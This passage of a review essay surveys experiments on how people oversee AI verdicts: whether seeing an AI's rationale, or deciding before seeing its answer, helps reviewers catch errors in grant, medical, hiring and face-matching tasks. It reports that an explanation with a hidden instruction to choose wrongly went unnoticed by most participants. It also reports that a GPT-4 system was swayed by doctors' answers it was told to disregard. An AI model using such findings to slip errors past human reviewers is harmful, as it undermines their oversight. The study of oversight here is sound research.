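Highlighting the path did not clearly change overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which took much more effort to solve. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and participants who got them accepted more wrong exits than those who saw highlights. In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50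 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, participants were willing to give up more pay for highlights in harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions.

In the largest mazes, hiding the explanation made people worse at catching errors. This is good evidence against withholding rationales in every case, but mazes suit explanations unusually well. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault, and anyone can recognise a wall, whereas a false sentence about invoices looks just like a true one. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI explanations are not this good and that the stakes were low. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that few explanations take much less work to check than the task itself, so developers may need to build ones that do. The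 experiments also provide no evidence about blind re-derivation, since participants in every comparison of overreliance saw the AI's suggested exit.

Fok and Weld (2023) make the stricter claim in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a map-colouring puzzle. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished map border by border.

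Fok and Weld's review covers 29 pairings of a study with a task. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and one of the five successes is the maze study.

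Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that an explanation helps only by letting the reviewer verify the verdict. It may also help by indicating that the AI system is unreliable on cases of this kind, for instance, so that reviewers rely more on their own knowledge. The objection is fair, but verification is still the most direct way for a rationale to expose a particular mistake.

For written rules, the argument implies that rejections are easier to verify than approvals. One failed condition is enough to reject an application, so a rationale can point to a single document that proves the rejection correct. An approval requires every condition to hold and every exception to be absent, which no single document can establish. Fok and Weld describe a similar difficulty with finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. A path to one exit proves little, and they expect an explanation to help only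 if it shows the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, the lost client's invoices prove little without the other clients' invoices.

Even an obviously flawed rationale may not save the reviewer any time, because the verdict could still be right for another reason, and the reviewer has to decide the case from scratch to find out.

An office could also show the reviewer where to look but hide the argument. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it seem more authoritative. "See invoice 14" is the first kind of cue, and a confident paragraph is the second. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a similar contrast on people checking AI answers against documents. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both made checking more efficient without reducing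 accuracy, but the explanations increased reliance on the AI, while the passages reduced it.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Withholding the rationale should help most where wrong verdicts are well argued. If the rationale for a wrong verdict usually contains a visible contradiction, reviewers who don't see it should catch fewer errors. Experiments that show people verdicts with and without rationales can test this, provided they include both well-argued wrong verdicts and ones whose rationales contain visible contradictions.

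Reviewers also have to be competent on their own. A blind reviewer who errs independently in 40% of the 1,000 cases would expose only 30 of the 50 AI errors and raise 380 false alarms. That is about 13 false alarms for every error found, compared with about two for the reviewer who errs in 10%. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

The case record also has to be complete. If a mistake is visible only in an invoice missing from the record, withholding the rationale will not help the reviewer find it.

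Blind re-derivation should catch more errors than verdict-first review, but the difference should be smaller if the reviewer has to record a deciding fact under both methods. Withholding the rationale should help less when the reviewer is an AI system from the same model family as the system it reviews, since the two will share many errors that have nothing to do with the rationale.

Showing the rationale should work better than hiding it when the file is long, the rationale points to a step that the reviewer can check quickly, and the reviewer would recognise a failure in that step. Showing a list of the documents the system relied on instead should save much of the same time. But the list will leave out any document that the system overlooked, and the reviewer may then miss it too.

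## Experiments on people: a verdict alone compared with a verdict and its rationale

Several recent experiments gave one group of people an AI system's verdict and another group the verdict with a rationale. They are the closest evidence on the first step of verdict-first review, when the reviewer sees the verdict but not the rationale. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the same comparison with mazes, where anyone could see that an explanation was wrong if its path went through a wall. Most explanations in the newer experiments are fluent text about less clear-cut questions, such as which ventures deserve funding or what disease a patient has.

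A rationale that only makes people agree with the AI more often will help them when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong. If the AI is usually right, average accuracy will rise even though people catch fewer of its errors, so it is important to look at the two kinds of case separately.

### Screening applications and predicting outcomes

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment on a task similar to grant review. They used 48 entries to a global health challenge from MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, and 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which entries should go through to the next round. The evaluators worked without AI, with only a verdict from GPT-4, or with the verdict and a rationale.

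Evaluators who saw the rationale followed the AI more often than those who saw only its verdict, but their decisions were no better. In the 2025 version of the study, both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators without it. In the latest version, described in Wright's (2026) *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the verdict without a rationale improved decisions. Lane and colleagues judged the decisions against those of an independent expert panel, which had four members according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow the AI's rejections, and they rejected substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced.

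An early draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, distinguishes between objective criteria, which evaluators could settle from facts, and subjective ones. Evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when they had its rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. This suggests that a rationale might do little harm on a condition like the 90-day limit, and more on one that someone has to interpret, such as "main income" in a city that has not defined it.

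The draft also reports that when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had the rationale. The rationale may have given careful people something to check, or people who already doubted the AI may have clicked more.

The panel's opinion is a weaker standard than a set of invoices. A verdict counted as wrong in this experiment because a few experts disagreed with it, and experts can disagree about whether a venture is promising in a way they can't about a figure like 30%.

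In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of the explanation matters. They gave 320 online participants 20 short profiles each. Half the participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One of the four groups saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

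Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation styles, or between any style and the prediction alone. But participants who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive text seems to have been less effective, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. This can happen without a noticeable change in accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept an extra five in every hundred of its right predictions and of its wrong ones, their accuracy rises by only two percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

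The participants could not have proved a prediction wrong, because a student's study time and family background do not determine whether he passes. The experiment is so better evidence about how explanations affect trust than about how they affect a reviewer who can check the answer, such as one who has the invoices that determine whether the freelancer qualifies.

### Diagnoses when the AI is right and when it is wrong

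*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of right and wrong AI advice on 257 medical students in China. Each student diagnosed 15 cases, dividing 100 points among five possible diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice was either a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities, each with or without an explanation. The AI was right in 73% of cases.

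When the AI was right, students with an explanation put an average of 93.7% on the correct diagnosis, compared with 87.4% for students without one. When the AI was wrong, the averages were 9.4% with an explanation and 14.3% without one. An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, breaks these results down by whether the student's own first diagnosis was correct.

*Average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis*

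| AI's advice | Student's first diagnosis | Before the advice | After the verdict alone | After the verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

An office needs its reviewers most when they are right and the AI is wrong. In those cases, the students lost 44 points when they saw the verdict alone and another 14 when they also saw the explanation, so withholding the explanation prevented only about a quarter of the loss. This is a reason to prefer blind re-derivation to verdict-first review, since a blind reviewer doesn't see the verdict either.

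Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students thought the AI was, based on how far they moved their points. When the AI was right, the students behaved as if it were 84% accurate when they saw only its advice and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation. So they trusted it too much even without an explanation. They also underestimated by 23% how much the explanations would sway them, so an office should not count on reviewers to know when a rationale is influencing them.

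When the AI was wrong, the students who saw probabilities without an explanation did best, reaching the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis with an explanation did worst, at 7.3%. When the AI was right, the second group did better than the first, at 95.6% compared with 85.7%.

On average, the explanations helped because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. This is a serious argument against withholding explanations, since a city would hardly use a less accurate system.

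The argument is weaker when somebody checks disagreements. In the experiment, the student's second answer was final, so doubting a correct diagnosis lowered the score. In verdict-first review, a reviewer who doubts a correct approval sends it to a senior officer, who can still confirm it, but a wrong approval goes out if the reviewer accepts it. Withholding the rationale may therefore take up more of the senior officer's time on correct verdicts while preventing wrong decisions.

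*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to three groups. Each group had 37 students, according to EndoAI (2026), a medical news site. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation, but groups this small could easily miss a gain of the size that Khanna and colleagues found. The trial does not show how often an AI system would write a plausible but false explanation.

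Experienced people may be harder to mislead. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and people without medical training judged images of skin lesions. The untrained participants trusted AI explanations both right and wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the physicians, who did best with the AI's prediction alone. However, DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports that the explanations made no significant difference to the physicians' accuracy. In the early draft by Lane and colleagues, rationales influenced experts and non-experts similarly, so an office should test its own staff before assuming that experience will protect them.

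### What the reviewer knows and where he looks

A reviewer sometimes knows something the AI system does not, such as the contents of a letter that arrived after the system decided the case. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning.

In one experiment, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. Each studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, the participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI did not have. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw the recommendation without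 reasoning, one saw it with brief reasoning, and one saw it with longer reasoning.

When participants had the extra rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% if they saw longer reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with longer reasoning.

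The improvement was smaller among people who saw the AI's reasoning partly because they started from a higher baseline. Chen and colleagues measured improvement against the first 20 candidates, where this group had done slightly better because they relied more on an AI that was more accurate than they were. Once they had better information than the AI, they still adjusted too little. Their agreement with it fell by about 9 points, compared with 11.5 points in the group without reasoning.

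Participants in this experiment, like the medical students in China, had recorded their own answers before seeing any AI output, but the rationale still influenced them. A reviewer who writes down a judgement first may therefore give it up too easily. Shortening the rationale would probably not help much, since brief reasoning increased agreement about as much as longer reasoning did.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking glasses to find out where people look when they have an explanation. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, reviewed suggested changes to a nursing schedule. They saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

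Participants spent a median of 63.5% of their viewing time on the schedule when the advice included explanations, compared with 71.2% when it didn't. The share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7% with explanations. They accepted about the same number of suggestions in both versions, averaging 4.50 out of six with explanations and 4.44 without.

This task is closer to rule application than most of the others. A schedule must follow rules such as a maximum of five working days in a row, and the staff could check each suggestion against the schedule. A grant reviewer who looked less at the invoices and more at the AI's paragraph would be less likely to notice the 30%. But some of the shift in attention was inevitable, because the version with explanations had more text to read, and the number of seconds spent on the schedule did not reliably change. The experiment also measured how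 many suggestions people accepted, not whether they missed any bad ones.

### Tasks in which rationales helped

Rationales clearly helped in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions and ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Twenty students saw only the answers, and another twenty also saw ChatGPT's explanations. Of the remaining two groups, one saw explanations by human experts and the other saw the AI's probabilities for each option.

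| | AI answer alone | AI answer and AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Corrected the AI's wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

With the explanations, students corrected more of the AI's mistakes and also accepted more of its right answers. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer mistakes. Perhaps the explanations for wrong answers contained flaws that students could find by comparing them with the question. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when people can use it to verify the answer.

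Checking an argument against a short passage resembles checking a rationale against a rule, so this result deserves more weight than the ones from visual tasks. But every student saw the same four wrong answers, so one or two explanations with obvious flaws could account for much of the improvement. The grant reviewer would also need to check the rationale against a whole file, where the decisive invoice may be on page 40.

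The same researchers got a different result when 100 students had to find the missing shape in visual puzzles. Students who saw an AI explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Radiologists also seemed to benefit from a rationale. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

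But the AI also gave better advice in the first group. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format.

The step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the shorter output. A third group, which saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, followed the AI's first choice in 80.0% of such cases. This suggests that the form of the rationale can matter more than whether there is one.

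People may also fail to recognise when a rationale would help them. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented what they privately knew and improved their accuracy.

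A rationale can help reviewers use their own knowledge by showing what the AI system has already taken into account. If it lists only three of the freelancer's invoices as the ones the system used, a reviewer who has found a fourth knows to add it. In the hiring experiment, however, people who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of what they knew.

Chan also found that people sometimes avoid explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override recommendations that would have maximised profit. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. An office that shows the rationale only when reviewers click a button therefore cannot rely on them to click it whenever the rationale would be useful.

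### Omitting a rationale and delaying it

The experiments described so far compare people who see a rationale with people who never do. In verdict-first review, the reviewer reads the rationale after making a first judgement. The experiments are therefore evidence about that first judgement, and the final one could be better or worse.

Reading the rationale after judging the verdict could lead a reviewer to drop a correct objection or to notice a fact they had missed. An experiment that omits the rationale cannot measure either effect.

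The delay could also change how carefully he checks the file before he reads the rationale. He might take less care because he knows an explanation is coming, or more care because the office will keep his first answer.

Few experiments have directly tested delayed rationales. Cohen and colleagues ran one with 27 master's students, who solved up to 16 visual puzzles each. The students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after each step.

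Seeing the explanation after the AI's answer made participants more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues also separated the results by whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, the students answered correctly in 33 of 98 trials (33.7%) both before and after the explanation. When it was right, they answered correctly in 70 of 108 trials (64.8%) before the explanation and 67 (62.0%) after it, a difference of three answers.

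This is weak evidence that a late explanation does little good or harm. The experiment doesn't test whether delaying an explanation is better than showing it from the start, because no group saw the AI's answer and explanation together. The puzzles are also a poor substitute for a grant file, since the students had to work out the rule themselves.

A better test would use realistic case files, some with planted misapplications, and randomly assign reviewers to see the verdict alone, the verdict and rationale together, or the verdict first and the rationale only after recording a judgement. The researchers would have to count both the correct and the mistaken objections that reviewers withdrew after reading the rationale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers catch, they would need about 385 judgements of wrong verdicts in each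 group, and more if each reviewer judged several cases.

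## Experiments on people: deciding the case before seeing the AI's verdict

In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, medical students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but the AI's wrong diagnoses still swayed them. The experiment could not show whether recording a diagnosis first helped, because every student did so.

Other experiments compare showing people an AI's answer from the start with having them commit to their own answer, see the AI's, and then give a final answer. Committing first is the same as the first half of blind re-derivation. The second half differs because in these experiments the person who gave the first answer also settles any disagreement with the AI.

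### Early results in favour

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, left it out of its list of ingredients and suggested replacing something else. A rationale can similarly leave out the freelancer's other clients.

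Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which were meant to make them think harder. They either chose first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People who used the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time.

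Those figures combine all three designs, only one of which required people to answer before seeing the AI's verdict. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, but the experiment doesn't establish that committing first works by itself. The protection was also far from complete, since people who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases. Across all cases, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% correct versus 56%). Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right.

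In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars on a task close to their daily work. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its assessment from the start and on 89% when they diagnosed the case themselves first. Most findings are absent in any one dog, so a radiologist who marked nothing would also have matched the AI 89% of the time. The findings that the AI flagged as present are more informative, and radiologists marked 71% of these as present when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they went first.

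Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, where the reference answers should be most reliable. When the AI was wrong about these findings, radiologists who decided before seeing its verdict were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With only 19 people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

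Earlier evidence was mixed too. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted slightly better when they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and one of their own that found no difference.

### Results that point the other way

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), making a prediction before seeing the AI's seems to have made people accept more wrong answers. The researchers recruited 300 people online and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The AI's predictions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, were right for 11 students and wrong for four. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest made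 their own first. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

People who predicted first were more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions, with or without an explanation. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, so someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but all the participants judged the same four wrong cases, and other cases might have produced a different result.

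Carelessness doesn't explain this result well. Participants earned £3 however well they did, but Spillner and colleagues point out that someone who didn't care could simply have kept their first answer, which would have reduced overreliance. The people who predicted first also took longer over the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

One experiment suggests how deciding before seeing an AI's answer can make people miss more of its errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. For some pairs, participants saw its answer next to the photographs. For others, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again.

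Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between answering before seeing the AI's answer and seeing it from the start. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first ended up with the same wrong answer about 38% of the time, compared with 28% when they could see the AI's answer from the start. This was despite the fact that people whose first answer was correct kept it 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them.

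Participants made most of these errors in their first answer. In 26% of the cases that the AI got wrong, they made the same mistake on their own, so they saw no contradiction and moved on to the next pair. In the remaining errors, they first answered correctly and then changed their answer. People who answer first have two chances to end up agreeing with a wrong AI, rather than the one chance they have when they answer only once.

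In a separate experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so for about 27% of the pairs and were no more accurate overall than when its answer was always visible.

### A trial in which the AI also changed its answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial of 70 American doctors, published in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. For each written case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for the task. It gave its own analysis and could compare it with the doctor's, criticising each diagnosis.

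Doctors who went first scored 75% using only conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. This three-point difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better.

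This is weak evidence about catching errors, because Everett and colleagues graded the quality of the doctors' answers and did not report separately on cases in which the AI was wrong. The AI working alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. Among doctors who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI, although it was instructed to disregard them while forming its own view. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues later checked 29 cases from each group and found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

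If an AI reads a reviewer's answer before giving its own, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right. In a grant office, the AI normally gives its verdict before a reviewer opens the file, so this problem doesn't arise. It would arise if the office let reviewers paste draft decisions into a chatbot and counted the reply as an independent check.

### When forcing people to think has no clear effect

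*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* the same year. In it, 373 participants judged the risk of violence with help from an AI that gave biased recommendations. Three cognitive forcing techniques failed to reduce the effect of that bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing includes delays and optional advice as well as having people answer first, so this result is evidence against the general approach more than against answering first.

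Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar divide between people. They measured how often participants chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong. Forcing raised this from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. An office can make every reviewer enter a verdict before seeing the AI's, but some will probably enter one without thinking the case through.

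In their own experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had a chatbot try to steer 150 people towards particular choices. Without any warning, people followed it 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Writing a response added no detectable benefit, although with 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest one.

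### How often people give up their first answer

Three of the experiments measured how often people changed their answer after the AI disagreed with it.

| Experiment | Task | First answer right | AI right | Changed after the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Findings on dog X-rays | About 90% | 94% | About 5% |
| Spillner and colleagues | Whether students will drop out | 67% | 73% | 35% |
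| Kokje and colleagues | Matching faces | About 88% | 92.5% | 44% |

An office should also worry about what reviewers do when the AI agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed 283 people who had made their own prediction first in the student task. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's prediction. About half of them seem to be the same participants as in the 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

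When the AI agreed with their first answer, participants took a little over half as long to give the second, and they reversed their first answer only 0.68% of the time. One of the explanations also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. All of them had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on.

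People seem to stop scrutinizing a case once the AI's verdict matches their own. If a grant reviewer overlooks the freelancer's other clients, decides to approve, and then sees that the AI system's verdict is also "approve", he will probably take this as confirmation and close the file.

### Why the results differ

Committing to an answer first can help most when seeing the AI's answer from the start makes people much less accurate. In the meal experiment, people without an AI were right in 49% of the cases that the AI got wrong, while people who saw its suggestion immediately were right in 8%. Delaying the suggestion could prevent some of that loss of accuracy. In the face-matching experiment, people's unaided first answers were right in 74% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and people who saw its answer from the start were right in 72%. There was hardly any loss to prevent, so asking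 for a second answer mainly gave people a chance to abandon a correct one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest treating forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes. Someone who has to answer first can't save effort by copying the AI, because he has already done the work. This fits the meal experiment, where many people who saw the suggestion right away probably never looked for the ingredient themselves. But a person who has done the work may still be unsure of the result and defer to an AI that disagrees.

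How easily people can check the disputed point probably matters too. Nothing in a student's record proves that he will drop out, so a participant who is right 67% of the time and thinks the AI does somewhat better has a good reason to move towards its prediction. By contrast, a grant reviewer who has calculated that the client supplied 30% of the freelancer's income can add up the invoices again. None of these experiments gave people a written rule and a document that settled the case, so grant reviewers may be less ready to defer to the AI than the participants were.

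Skill may explain why the radiologists changed so few answers, since they had a median of nine years' experience and were doing familiar work. However, Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that people dislike reopening a finished analysis or reversing a decision, and that reluctance would preserve wrong answers along with right ones. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' experiment were also professionals, but they changed their answers much more readily. All 14 who went first and never asked the AI a question still changed something after reading its output. The radiologists saw only a yes-or-no flag and a percentage for each finding, whereas the doctors read a reasoned critique of their diagnoses. The difference in how readily they changed their answers fits the evidence that rationales increase agreement, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

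Resisting the AI does more harm the more accurate the AI is. In the X-ray experiment, deciding before seeing the AI's verdict raised accuracy by about four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about two when the AI was right. If those differences are real, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and an office would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong that often.

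### Sending disagreements to someone else

That calculation applies only when the reviewer makes the final decision, and in blind re-derivation he does not. The first answers in these experiments are therefore better evidence about that protocol than the final answers.

Based on the results Kokje and colleagues report, the AI would be wrong on 75 of every 1,000 pairs of faces. People's first answers would contradict it on 56 of those and repeat its mistake on the other 19. They would also wrongly contradict it on 98 of the pairs it got right, for a total of 154 disagreements.

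When participants resolved the disagreements themselves, they got about 68% of them right. They gave up 9 correct answers and kept 40 wrong ones. Another 19 errors caused no disagreement, for a total of 68 wrong decisions.

*Wrong decisions per 1,000 pairs of faces. The last two rows are calculations, since nobody in the experiment acted as a separate resolver.*

| Procedure | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
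| AI alone | 75 |
| Participant sees the AI's answer from the start | 77 |
| Participant answers first and resolves disagreements alone | 68 |
| Someone else resolves disagreements and is right 80% of the time | 50 |
| Someone else resolves disagreements and is right 90% of the time | 35 |

Even a perfect resolver would leave the 19 errors that nobody noticed, which are about a quarter of the AI's mistakes and more than independent errors would produce. Under the formula Ghanem and Al-Bander use, these figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.12 between the participants' errors and the AI's. This is a real measurement for people and an AI, but it rests on only nine pairs of faces that the AI got wrong.

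Whether a separate resolver could reach 80% or 90% depends on the task. Disputed cases are harder than average, and a second person looking at two similar faces may do no better than the first. A senior officer in the grant office, by contrast, can check invoices. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would take as much care over their first answer if they couldn't revise it, though they might take more.

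The reviewer's confidence could help the senior officer decide where to look first. After the AI contradicted them, Kokje and colleagues' participants were more confident when they correctly rejected its answer than when they wrongly rejected it. But people who correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who made mistakes, so the officer cannot use confidence to settle a disagreement.

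Reviewers should not decide which disagreements to pass on. The veterinary radiologists could say whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, those who had made their own assessment first wanted a second opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for those who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. The numbers are small and uncertain, but people who have committed to an answer may be less inclined to ask for help. In the grant office, the software should automatically send every disagreement to the senior officer, even when the reviewer feels certain.

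## Experiments on people: checking the deciding facts from the evidence

A grant reviewer has documents that can settle the case, which the participants who predicted student dropout did not have. Other experiments gave participants such evidence, and some varied how much of the AI's reasoning people saw. These experiments come closest to testing the independent fact check, although in most of them an AI chose the evidence or wrote the questions.

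### Quotations without the AI's judgement

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a judgement. Its judgements matched the raters' labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online who worked without it.

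The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Ten groups of about 72 people each then judged these and other sentences. One group saw no AI output, eight saw different parts of it, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite answers.

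*Accuracy on the 280 sentences, by what people saw*

| Display | All | AI's judgement right | AI's judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.

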